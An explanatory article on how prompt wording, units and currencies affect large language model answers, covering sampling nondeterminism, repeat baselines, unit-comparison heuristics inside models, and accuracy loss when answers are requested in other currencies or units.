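# How units and wording in prompts change language model answers, and why tests should resemble real use

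## When two prompts ask the same question

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the continuation serves as the answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their users phrase the same request in many ways. For example, a chemist might type "How much sodium chloride is in 15 millilitres of soy sauce?" A cook would write "a tablespoon" instead of "15 millilitres", and most people would write "salt" instead of "sodium chloride".

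These are prompt variants, or versions of a prompt that ask for the same thing. Table salt is sodium chloride and a tablespoon holds 15 millilitres (20 in Australia), so outside Australia the amount in the answer should be the same each time, a little over two grams for an ordinary soy sauce. The rest of the reply can differ without misleading anyone. For example, the chemist may get an extra decimal place and the cook a remark about low-salt brands.

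Models do not always give the same answer to two prompts that have the same meaning. This raises the questions of how much units and wording change a model's answers, and what that implies for testing, since most tests use one tidy form of each question and users do not. The implications for testing depend partly on ecological validity, meaning how well behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in real use. But before anyone can attribute a change in the answer to a change in the prompt, they need to know how much the answer varies when the prompt stays the same.

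### Why one prompt can give several answers

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often words or pieces of words. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that tokens do not correspond to the smallest meaningful parts of a language, and some tokens mean nothing on their own. "330 centimeters" and "3.3 meters" are different sequences of tokens. Nothing in the input marks them as the same length, so the model must learn any link between them in training.

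The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software around it then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. It usually picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours more likely tokens, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks the most likely one. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different pick early on can change the rest of the reply.

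Suppose a model gives answer A to a question 90% of the time and answer B otherwise. Two runs of the identical prompt will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. An experimenter who asked many such questions once in each of two wordings would find that about 18% of the answers changed, even if the wording had no effect. The figure falls to about 2% if the model gives answer A 99% of the time, and rises to 50% if it gives each answer half the time.

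Setting the temperature to zero reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, although in principle it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

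This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. A user's answer therefore depends very slightly on how busy the service is. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

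Differences this small can change which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that at temperatures above zero, they have little effect on tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Model providers also acknowledge the variation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that Google describes its outputs as "mostly" deterministic and that Anthropic recommends sampling several times to check for consistency.

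### The repeat baseline

Running the identical prompt again shows how often the model's answer changes even when the wording does not. This is the repeat baseline, and a difference between two wordings counts as an effect of wording only if it exceeds that baseline.

The count should be of different answers, not different strings of text. The 80 Feynman texts first split in how they worded his birthplace, but they didn't disagree about it, because Queens is in New York City. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked a range of open models each question of a general-knowledge test ten times, and called an answer consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. At a low temperature of 0.3, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters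 (the numbers adjusted during training) was consistent on 79% of the questions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama on 98%. At a temperature of 1.0, the smaller model was consistent on 50% and the larger on 94%.

Yet the smaller model's overall score barely moved. At a temperature of 1.0, it averaged 61.6% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across repetitions. It answered half the questions inconsistently, but those changes cancelled out in the average. A steady benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a user who repeats a question will get the same answer.

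A study of medical questions shows what the baseline does to a headline number. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions about treatments together with summaries of the relevant clinical trials. When one prompt asked whether a treatment works and its partner whether it does not work, or used some similar pair of opposites, the two replies reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. Taken alone, that suggests that wording upset more than a quarter of the conclusions. But two runs of the same positive question agreed only 76.2% of the time. The wording accounts for about four points, and the rest was there already. (Another model classified the conclusions, so some of the disagreement may come from the grading.)

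Even a clear margin over the repeat baseline does not show which feature of the new wording matters. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1's flip rate, the share of answers that changed, was 14.9%. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence instead, the flip rate was 14.1%. In a second experiment, on two Llama 3.1 models, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated runs of the same prompt would produce, but 12 of those 14 did not clearly exceed the change from paraphrases of similar size. A claim about the effect of a particular change, such as a swap of units, should therefore be tested against both repeated runs of the same prompt and some other harmless change.

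Many studies skip repeat runs because each one costs money. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models on altered versions of eight benchmarks, with a single run for each. They say that their estimate of the variation due to prompts is therefore an upper bound. How much this matters depends on the outcome being measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality and repeat sampling explained 11%, while for fluency prompts explained 4% and repeat sampling 34%.

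### Changes that should leave the answer identical

A change of unit or wording preserves meaning if it leaves the correct answer the same, apart from conversion. For changes that need no conversion, *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) states this requirement formally as π\*(x) = π\*(Φ(x)), where Φ is the change, x is the prompt and π\* is an ideal model. What counts as equal depends on the task. For a sum it means the same number, and for an essay question it might mean the same position in other words.

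*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) gives the example "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Rewriting 110 cm as 1.1 m passes this test, because 1.2 m is still larger. A change of wording can pass too. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) pairs a question about the official language of France with "Which language holds official status in France?", and contrasts both with a question about the national currency, which looks similar but has a different answer. Similarly, in the soy sauce example, "sodium" looks like a synonym for "salt", but sodium makes up only about two fifths of salt's weight, so swapping the words lowers the right answer from a little over two grams to a little under one.

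Researchers have two ways to make sure that changing a prompt doesn't change the question. One is to build the variants from exact arithmetic. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) did this with word problems. In one, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, and the solver must give the total length in metres. The answer is 36.3 metres, the same as for boards of 3.3 metres. Mistral Small 4, an open model, multiplied 11 by 330 and answered "3630 meters".

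Ordinary rewording has no conversion factor, so somebody has to judge whether the new prompt still asks the same question. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information the question needs. They had a model check samples of every type of change and three human experts check the riskiest types. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the reworded prompt kept all the crucial information.

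A model that replied "3630 meters" to both versions of the carpenter's problem would be consistent but wrong. Atta-Duncan therefore counts consistent errors separately; they occurred on no more than 0.3% of problems for any of the five systems. Comparing accuracy scores also cannot settle whether the answers changed, because two sets of answers can each be half right without agreeing on a single question, as *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) observes.

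### Changes that should only convert the answer

The correct answer to "What does a litre of water weigh in grams?" is about 1,000. If the question is changed to ounces, the correct answer is about 35.3, which is the same weight. If f(x) is the correct answer to the original prompt, the answer to the new one should be k × f(x), where k is a fixed conversion factor. Converting temperature also requires adding a constant, since 20 °C is 1.8 × 20 + 32 = 68 °F.

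A fair test converts the answer back to the original unit before comparing. It also allows for rounding, because people and models round to convenient numbers in whatever unit they are using. A reply of "35 ounces" converts back to about 992 grams, and a test should not treat that rounding difference as a contradiction. The tolerance needs to be chosen with care, though, because a generous one can hide a real shift in the answer.

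Unit conversion is the strictest example of a prompt change that should change the answer in a predictable way. CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, has separate tests for answers that should stay the same and answers that should move in a known direction. For example, if a model names the same river when asked which of two is longer and then which is shorter, one of its answers is wrong.

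### Wording that carries information

Two prompts that ask the same question sometimes call for different answers. "What is the pathophysiology of myocardial infarction?" and "What happens in a heart attack?" concern the same event, but the technical wording suggests a reader with medical training, while the lay wording suggests one who would rather hear about a blocked artery than about ischaemic necrosis. Giving both readers the same paragraph would serve one of them badly. The facts, any advice, and how urgent the matter is should still be the same in both answers.

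This limits what a flip rate can prove. Yang and colleagues stress that their method detects sensitivity but does not show whether it is appropriate, since details such as a patient's sex are sometimes medically relevant. They add that no rewording of a clinical case is guaranteed to preserve its meaning, because even small changes can shift the emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable.

People could disagree about whether one pair of questions from Yun and colleagues asks the same thing. The technical version is "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" The plain version is "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" The team that reviewed the plain versions included a physician and a health communication expert, and it dropped five topics, some because they had no accurate plain version. The plain question is a reasonable translation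 for a patient who already has the diagnosis.

The plain-language question is much broader when it comes from a stranger. Uterine carcinosarcoma is a rare and aggressive disease, while "womb cancer" covers several more common ones, and "treatment after surgery" could include hormone therapy. A careful doctor might well answer the two questions differently. This was less of a problem in the experiment because both versions came with the same trial summaries, from which the model could identify the type of cancer. Without the summaries, a difference between the two replies would be hard to call an error.

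### Types of model

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which may well follow a question with another question, because its training text includes lists of questions. Further training on requests paired with good responses turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the type used in ordinary chatbots. Reasoning models receive still more training and write out intermediate steps before they answer. Prompts can also elicit this step-by-step reasoning, called chain of thought, from many instruction-tuned models. Some recent models can run with or without this reasoning depending on a setting, so a result for "GPT-5" is hard to interpret unless the setting is reported. Romanou and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

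Instruction tuning seems to make answers more repeatable. At the low temperature, Pinhanez and colleagues found the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 consistent on 53% of questions and the tuned version on 79%. Tuning's effect on sensitivity to wording is less clear. It raises average performance but leaves the sensitivity largely intact, according to the literature review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive than their base models. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites an analysis that links such training with lower sensitivity, but notes that most studies compare different models rather than one model before and after tuning. These findings can all be true, because a model can answer each of two wordings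 the same way every time and still answer the two differently.

Step-by-step reasoning helps more with some failures than with others. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare things such as the lengths of two rivers. The models' direct answers often contradicted the figures they gave for each river separately, and swapping the order of the names changed the results. When the models wrote out their reasoning, their choices followed their own figures more closely. Reasoning helped only slightly with messy input. Romanou and colleagues found that typos, missing small words and stray spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.79 percentage points without written reasoning and by 2.38 with it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, are the newest commercial models in these experiments,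 and the figures may not carry over to their successors.

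## How models compare quantities written in different units

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, by Mutsumi Sasaki and colleagues, uses thousands of questions, such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, to study how a model arrives at its answer. A model could convert both lengths to one unit and compare the numbers, or it could take shortcuts, such as favouring the bigger number or the bigger unit. Both methods give the right answer to most questions, so telling them apart requires questions where the shortcuts fail.

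### The task and the Quantity Margin

Sasaki and colleagues used five sets of units: metric lengths from millimetres to kilometres, imperial lengths from inches to miles, metric masses from milligrams to tonnes, and two sets that mixed metric and imperial units, one for length and one for mass. The numbers ran from 0.001 to just under 10,000. Seven open models answered the questions without writing any reasoning first. Five were base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and two were instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

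The study measures how close a comparison is with a formula called the Quantity Margin:

QM = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units relative to some base unit. The logarithms are base 10, so a margin of 1 means the first quantity is ten times the second. If the margin is negative, the second quantity is larger.

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with the metre as the base unit, s₁ is 0.01 and s₂ is 1. The margin is then 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04. The minus sign means 1.2 m is larger, and the small margin means the two lengths are nearly equal.

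The first half of the formula compares the numbers and the second half compares the units. For 900 g against 1 kg, the numbers contribute +2.95 and the units contribute −3, which leaves a margin of about −0.05. Someone who compared only the numbers would wrongly choose 900 g, while someone who compared only the units would correctly choose 1 kg but would also wrongly choose it over 1,100 g.

Every close comparison between two different metric units involves this conflict. The units in the metric sets differ by at least a factor of ten, so two quantities can be nearly equal only if the smaller unit has the larger number.

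### Accuracy falls when the quantities are close

The models did well on easy comparisons and much worse on close ones. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, the smallest base model, where guessing would score 50%:

| Size of the larger quantity relative to the smaller | Accuracy when the first is larger | Accuracy when the second is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.6 times | 75% | 79% |
| 1.6 to 3.2 times | 87% | 88% |
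| 3.2 to 10 times | 92% | 93% |
| 10 to 100 times | 100% | 100% |

For all seven models, mixed metric-imperial pairs tended to be harder than pairs from a single system, and imperial lengths were generally harder than metric ones. This may be because the conversion factors are less convenient. A mile is 1,609.344 metres, while a kilometre is 1,000.

Wording also had some effect. Models tended to answer better when asked for the larger quantity rather than the smaller, and when the unit was written as "centimeter" rather than "cm", though neither tendency held in every setting. Swapping the order of the two quantities changed which one Qwen3-4B-Base chose in about 6% of questions. The researchers also wrote every number to three decimal places, which few people would do, but this seems to have mattered little. When they removed the trailing zeros, so that 1.230 became 1.23, the model changed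 its choice in only 1.7% of the affected questions.

### Predicting what the model will prefer

Accuracy alone doesn't show how the model chooses, so Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. They took the average log-probability per token that the model gave to the first quantity as its answer and subtracted the same figure for the second quantity. They then fitted linear regressions on 20,000 questions to predict this preference from features of the question, and tested them on 5,000 others.

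If the model converts exactly and then compares, its preference should depend on the true margin, but if it relies on shortcuts, cruder features might predict its preference better. The crudest pair of features used only signs, which show which number is larger and which unit is larger, but not by how much. The table shows how much of the variation in preference each set of features explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close" questions have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

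| Features | All questions, linear regression | Close questions, linear regression | Close questions, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True margin | 69% | 2% | 36% |
| Size of each quantity on a common scale | 69% | 4% | 36% |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 71% | 6% | 74% |
| Signs of those two differences | 82% | 76% | not tested |

On close questions, the model's preference depended much more on which side had the bigger number and which had the bigger unit than on which length was greater. Those two factors explained 76% of the variation in its preference, compared with 2% for the true margin between the lengths. They are not enough to determine the correct answer, because they are the same for 90 cm against 1 m as for 110 cm against 1 m, and those two questions have opposite answers.

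The 2% figure overstates the contrast. The regression fits one straight line to all the questions, including those where one length is thousands of times the other, so the line's predictions change little across the close questions. If a model were always right and always equally confident, and were tested on margins spread evenly from −6 to 6, the best straight line through its preferences would explain only about 5% of the variation on close questions, even though the true margin determines every answer.

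The small neural networks in the last column are a fairer test because they can fit curves. They reach 36% when given the true margin and 74% when given the two separate differences. This gap is still large and hard to explain if the language model only converts and compares. A network that receives both differences can add them to get the margin, so any improvement over the margin alone must come from information that an exact conversion would discard.

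The 76% figure is also specific to one model and one set of units. The signs explained 71% of the variation on close imperial lengths and 72% on close metric masses. On close lengths that mixed the two systems, they did slightly worse than a constant guess, probably because a sign treats a yard against a metre, which differ by less than a tenth, the same way as a millimetre against a mile. On these mixed lengths, features that also recorded the rough size of the differences explained 30% of the variation, and the study's full collection of shortcuts explained 64%.

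### Changing the comparison inside the model

A regression can show that the cues correlate with the model's preferences, but not that they cause those preferences. To test whether they do, Sasaki and colleagues altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns to find a part of the activations that corresponds to a chosen variable. They looked for one part that corresponds to the difference between the numbers and another for the difference between the units.

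The researchers then replaced those parts with the matching parts from other questions. Suppose the original question is "Which is larger, 3 m or 8 m?" One replacement comes from a question comparing 50 cm with 2 m, where the first number is 25 times the second. The other comes from a question comparing 6 cm with 9 mm, where the first unit is ten times the second. If the two parts do what the researchers think, the model should respond as though the first quantity were 250 times the second and switch its answer from 8 m to 3 m.

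In Qwen3-4B-Base, the output matched such predictions 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 50% by chance. On matched questions, replacing the number and unit differences worked 89% of the time, compared with 81% for replacing the parts of the activations that correspond to each quantity's size on a common scale. When the researchers used random parts of the activations or swapped the two donors, the results fell to about chance.

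This is good evidence that the model compares the numbers and the units partly separately, and that these comparisons affect its answer. It is weaker evidence that the comparisons are crude, because the experiment predicted each answer by adding the two differences in full, and their sum is exactly the Quantity Margin. A model that computed both differences precisely and added them would always be right, without converting centimetres to metres. The evidence that the model uses rough cues comes from the regressions and its mistakes.

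### Whether the model also has a common scale

A weighted mix of cues doesn't rule out conversion to a common scale. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts and exact computation may coexist in one model, and that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism. The 81% result for the common-scale parts also suggests that the model represents something like the overall size of each quantity, and that this representation influences its output.

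A related experiment shows how a model could have a common scale and still answer badly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" These numbers have no units, but the question still requires comparing quantities written in two different ways. The researchers trained probes, which are simple formulas for estimating information from a model's activations. In Mistral-7B, a single probe recovered the size of numbers in both notations with a median error of about 2.3%. Other probes identified the larger number in 94% to 99% of cases across seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

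The models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always named the second number, whatever the two numbers were. GPT-4.1, a much stronger commercial model, was right 94% of the time, but it too made more mistakes when the numbers were close.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so these results don't prove that the models had computed the comparison but failed to output it. But training on the task raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and to 95% when the training also rewarded activations from which a probe could read the comparison. That fits the idea that the models already had much of the necessary information but were bad at turning it into an answer.

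### Unfamiliar digits and separators

Models can also read a number correctly and then fail to calculate with it. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote 336 arithmetic problems using 20 other sets of digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 all converted numbers in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, into ordinary digits without a mistake, and they did well on most of the other scripts. But when the arithmetic problems used unfamiliar digits, accuracy fell by roughly 66% to 87% on average.

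Telling the models the script's name made no noticeable difference. Writing the operation, such as addition, in a language that uses the script helped, and giving the models a list that matched each digit to its ordinary equivalent helped most.

Changing only the commas and full stops did less harm. For some models, numbers with standard commas, such as 922,436.38, gave results as good as or better than numbers without them, so typing 1,729 instead of 1729 should usually matter little. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and did consistently badly on numbers with separators. Reddy and colleagues note that it was the only model known to split numbers into single digits, though they don't think this fully explains the result.

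The models did worse when they had to answer in the same format as the question. They did worst with the style common in continental Europe and Latin America, which writes 922,436.38 as 922.436,38. Training text contains fewer numbers in this style, and Reddy and colleagues found that many of the digit groups separated by full stops were internet addresses, not quantities in a calculation. Explaining the separators barely helped, but giving two solved examples improved performance by 20% to 60%. The study did not test prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and it did not let the models use a calculator.

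### Writing out the conversion

Another way to avoid the problem is to convert the units before comparing quantities. Park, Ryu and Choi (2022), in *Do Language Models Understand Measurements?*, tried this with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They used a simple program to rewrite every measurement in units without prefixes, so that 2.5 mg became 0.0025 g. This raised BERT's accuracy on comparisons from 81% to 88%.

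The same rewriting lowered BERT's accuracy from 77% to 70% on the task of judging whether a medical measurement was normal. BERT seems to have learned the normal ranges in their customary units, so a conversion that helps it compare quantities can make it worse at recalling facts.

Later models can write out the conversion themselves. *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy on unit conversions in English from 48% to 77%, but Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters stayed at 44%. Missing conversion factors were not the main cause of ChatGPT's errors, since it scored 80% with worked examples in the prompt and 76% when the prompt also included the factors.

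Sasaki and colleagues give examples from a reasoning version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it wrote that 4.597 cm is 45.97 mm and then correctly chose 46.431 mm. The conversion makes a hard comparison easy, since Yuchi and colleagues found that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. When comparing 53.358 cm with 0.047 mm, the model also converted, but it called 0.047 mm "a tiny fraction of a millimeter", which is closer to a shortcut.

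The cue explanation therefore probably doesn't apply to a model that converts the units correctly before it answers, because its final choice would depend on the converted numbers rather than on cues in the original ones. But the study did not measure the reasoning model's accuracy, and its methods are hard to apply to such models because the information needed for the comparison may be spread over many generated tokens.

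Results from Atta-Duncan's word problems are consistent with this, although they don't isolate the effect of written working. When the problems used smaller units, three versions of Qwen3.5 still answered more than 99% correctly, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 97% correctly. Mistral Small 4 fell from 98% to 70%, and 265 of its 301 wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten, as in the carpenter's problem. Its typical reply was 11 tokens, which leaves little room for a conversion. The Qwen models typically wrote 170 to 200 tokens, even with their reasoning mode turned off.

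Mistral's failures also depended on the type of problem. It answered 98% of the questions about combined volumes correctly, but only 44% of those that required multiplying a length, like the one about the carpenter's boards. A single score for "unit conversion" would hide the fact that it could convert units in some problems.

Written reasoning can introduce its own unit errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of solutions to school maths problems and asked them to finish. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the models have to give the total in hours. The original solution reaches 240 minutes, while the altered one gives the same time as 14,400 seconds, which is correct but makes the next step harder. Changes like this lowered accuracy by more than 5% even in mid-sized models. The test used only 100 problems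 for each kind of change. It also doesn't show how often models would make such errors in their own reasoning, because they had to continue from someone else's choice of unit.

The 13 models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but there seems to be no published test of the newest commercial models on the simple comparison task. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tests more recent frontier models with and without extended reasoning, but on numbers in forms such as fractions and scientific notation, not on units. When current models write out the conversion, they probably make few mistakes on questions such as whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m. It is unknown whether they still rely on the bigger number or the bigger unit when they answer immediately.

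## Asking for the answer in another unit or currency

A model can answer a question such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" from cues in the numbers and units, as Sasaki and colleagues found, because the question contains both quantities. To answer "What was Australia's GDP per capita in 2021, in Japanese yen?", the model has to supply the figure from what it learned in training, and it probably learned that figure in a different currency.

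Economists usually report GDP per capita, a country's yearly output divided by its population, in US dollars. Training text therefore repeats the dollar figure many times and may never give the yen figure. To answer in yen, a model that knows only the dollar figure has to recall it, recall the exchange rate, and multiply. This is easy with the steps written out, but a model that must reply with a bare number can't write the dollar figure down first, so it has to do most of the calculation before it produces the first digit. It may get a step wrong, or skip the conversion and give the dollar figure as if it were yen.

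### A conversion by hand

Australia's GDP per capita in 2021 was roughly $60,000, and a dollar bought about 109.65 yen on average that year, so the answer is about 60,000 × 109.65, or 6,579,000 yen. The table shows what happens when one step goes wrong. The last column gives each answer's score, which is 100 minus the percentage error, with a minimum of 0. This scoring rule comes from the main study on this subject, *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025).

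| What the model does | Answer in yen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 6,579,000 | 100 |
| Recalls $54,000 instead of $60,000 | 5,921,100 | 90 |
| Uses a rate of 120 yen | 7,200,000 | 91 |
| Drops a zero | 657,900 | 10 |
| Skips the conversion | 60,000 | 1 |

Moderate errors in the remembered figure or the exchange rate lower the score only slightly, and they can cancel each other out. A model that made the first two mistakes together would score about 98. Skipping the conversion makes the answer useless, even though the model had the exact dollar figure.

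### How much accuracy the models lost

Bui and colleagues tested seven open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters: three versions of Llama, two of Qwen2.5 and two of Aya Expanse. They asked for the GDP per capita of 148 countries in each of 112 currencies. They also asked for the prices of foods such as rice and beans in 76 countries, for food prices in the United States, and for distances between large cities in Germany, Russia, China, Japan and the United States. The food and distance questions each used ten units, from kilometres and miles to obsolete ones such as the Cape foot. The researchers told the models to reply with a number and no explanation.

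To compare answers in different units, the researchers converted them back to a common unit and calculated:

score = 100 × (1 − average of min(|p − y| / y, 1))

Here p is the model's answer and y is the correct one. A score of 76 means the answers were off by about 24% on average. The cap of 1 stops a few absurd answers from ruining the average, but it also makes the score lopsided. An answer half the correct amount scores 50, while one twice the correct amount scores 0, the same as one a thousand times too large.

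The researchers first left the unit out of the prompt to find each model's default. About 80% of the GDP answers were in US dollars and 17% in the country's own currency. For food prices, the models always used pounds for the United States and kilograms for the other countries. They gave distances in kilometres for the other four countries, and in miles 73% of the time for the United States.

The models usually did best in the default unit. It gave the highest score in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset, and in 22 of those the lead over the second-best unit was statistically significant. Only one of the seven exceptions was. These are the average scores for some of the units that people might plausibly ask for:

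| Question | Default unit | Another unit |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per capita | 63 (US dollars) | 53 (euros), 39 (the country's own currency) |
| Food prices outside the US | 42 (kilograms) | 25 (pounds) |
| US food prices | 66 (pounds) | 57 (kilograms) |
| Distances outside the US | 64 (kilometres) | 55 (miles) |
| US distances | 79 (miles) | 78 (kilometres) |

The study has no baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt, but random variation between runs would affect answers in the default unit too, so it is unlikely to explain gaps this consistent.

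The size of the loss depended on the direction of the conversion. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 57 to 29 when pounds replaced kilograms in the questions about food outside the United States. For American food, it scored 73 in pounds and 75 in kilograms. The model must usually have converted the American prices correctly, or learned them per kilogram, because a price per pound given as the price per kilogram is 55% too low and scores only 45. The reverse mistake gives 2.2 times the correct price and scores 0, but this uneven scoring does not explain the model's 75.

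### Currencies of rich and poor countries

Scores were lowest for currencies such as the Uzbek som and the Sudanese pound, averaging about 1. Across the three largest models, currencies of high-income countries averaged 43. Bui and colleagues describe this as 34% better than currencies of low-income countries. They seem to mean 34 percentage points, which would put the low-income currencies at about 9.

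For someone in Sudan who wants an answer in Sudanese pounds, that is a serious failure. It is weaker evidence that the models have learned less about poor countries' currencies, because the size of the exchange rate also affects the score. The best-scoring alternatives to the US dollar were the euro, the British pound and the Australian, Canadian, Singapore and New Zealand dollars, each worth between about 0.7 and 1.4 US dollars in 2021. A model that always gave the exact dollar figure, whatever currency was requested, would still score 82 for euros but less than 1 for Sudanese pounds, at about 300 to the dollar.

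The size of the exchange rate doesn't fully explain the lower scores, though. Bui and colleagues also wrote prompts in each currency's language. With Korean prompts, Llama 3.3 scored 38 points lower in won than in dollars. With Turkish prompts, it scored 57 points lower in lira than in dollars, although a dollar bought only about 10 lira, compared with more than 1,100 won. The lira lost over 40% of its value against the dollar during 2021, so the model may have had trouble recalling a suitable rate.

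Exchange rates also add noise to the scores. The researchers scored the models using the most favourable rate of the year, which should make the gap between dollars and other currencies look smaller than it is. But for some countries the official rate was far from the one people paid. The study's table lists 1,507.5 Lebanese pounds to the dollar, while by the end of 2021 the street price was more than ten times that. A model that had learned the street price would have got no credit. The exact ranking of currencies is therefore unreliable, but the general finding doesn't depend on it, because kilograms and miles have fixed conversion factors and the models lost accuracy with those units too.

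Currency also seems to matter less when the prompt supplies the amounts. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) had models choose between options with different features and prices, then converted the prices from Hong Kong dollars to US dollars. The amounts the models were apparently willing to pay stayed broadly similar. The models did not have to recall anything or convert the prices themselves.

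### What reasoning repairs and what it costs

If models struggle because they have to do all the steps at once, writing the steps out should help. Bui and colleagues tested this by either asking for the default-unit figure, the conversion factor and the final conversion in separate prompts, or telling the model to explain briefly before answering. The table shows the average loss across all alternative units, relative to a direct answer in the default unit. "Large" means the three models with at least 70 billion parameters.

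| Question | Large, direct | Large, with explanation | Small, direct | Small, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per capita | 72% | none | 77% | 44% |
| Food prices outside the US | 59% | 8% | 33% | 14% |
| US food prices | 29% | 9% | 34% | 33% |
| Distances outside the US | 58% | 4% | 64% | 42% |
| US distances | 73% | 8% | 74% | 50% |

The obsolete units lower these averages. Llama 3.3, for example, lost only about three points on American distances when kilometres replaced miles. But the large models' strong recovery supports the explanation that they know the fact and fail at the conversion. Their written reasoning supports it too, because the models started from US dollars in 91% of the currency questions, whatever currency the prompt asked for. The small models recovered much less, so for them the separate steps must have been unreliable too.

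The explanations made replies longer, and providers charge by the token. At one provider's prices for Llama 3.3, they raised the average cost over that of a direct answer by 302% for currencies and by 185% to 210% for weights and distances. Bui and colleagues argue that this is unfair to people in poorer countries, who would have to pay more for an answer in their own currency than an American pays for one in dollars.

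The argument is sound for a service that answers dollar questions directly and reasons only when it has to convert. But the 302% figure comes from comparing an explanation with a bare number only a few tokens long. If a model reasons before every answer, the American also pays for most of that reasoning, so the extra cost of the conversion is smaller. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that a search tool or a unit converter would work better, though they expect people to ask a chatbot anyway.

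A model's age affects the size of the loss more than its cause. Newer models make far fewer calculation mistakes. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested current models on medical physics calculations, and four of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, reached the benchmark's ceiling. The researchers read every answer from those four that had been marked incorrect and found a model error in only five. In *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, GPT-5 and o1-mini made no apparent mathematical errors.

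These tests don't require models to recall a figure in one currency and give it in another, so they don't replace the experiment by Bui and colleagues. A current model that reasons or uses a search tool would probably lose little accuracy on the experiment's questions. The 2024 results don't show whether it would still lose accuracy if it had to answer immediately.

### The unit that suits the user

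When the user doesn't name a unit, the model also has to choose one. In the study by Bui and colleagues, the default units followed the subject of the question, with pounds for chicken in the US and kilometres for distances in Japan. But a French tourist asking about the price of chicken in Chicago might prefer kilograms.

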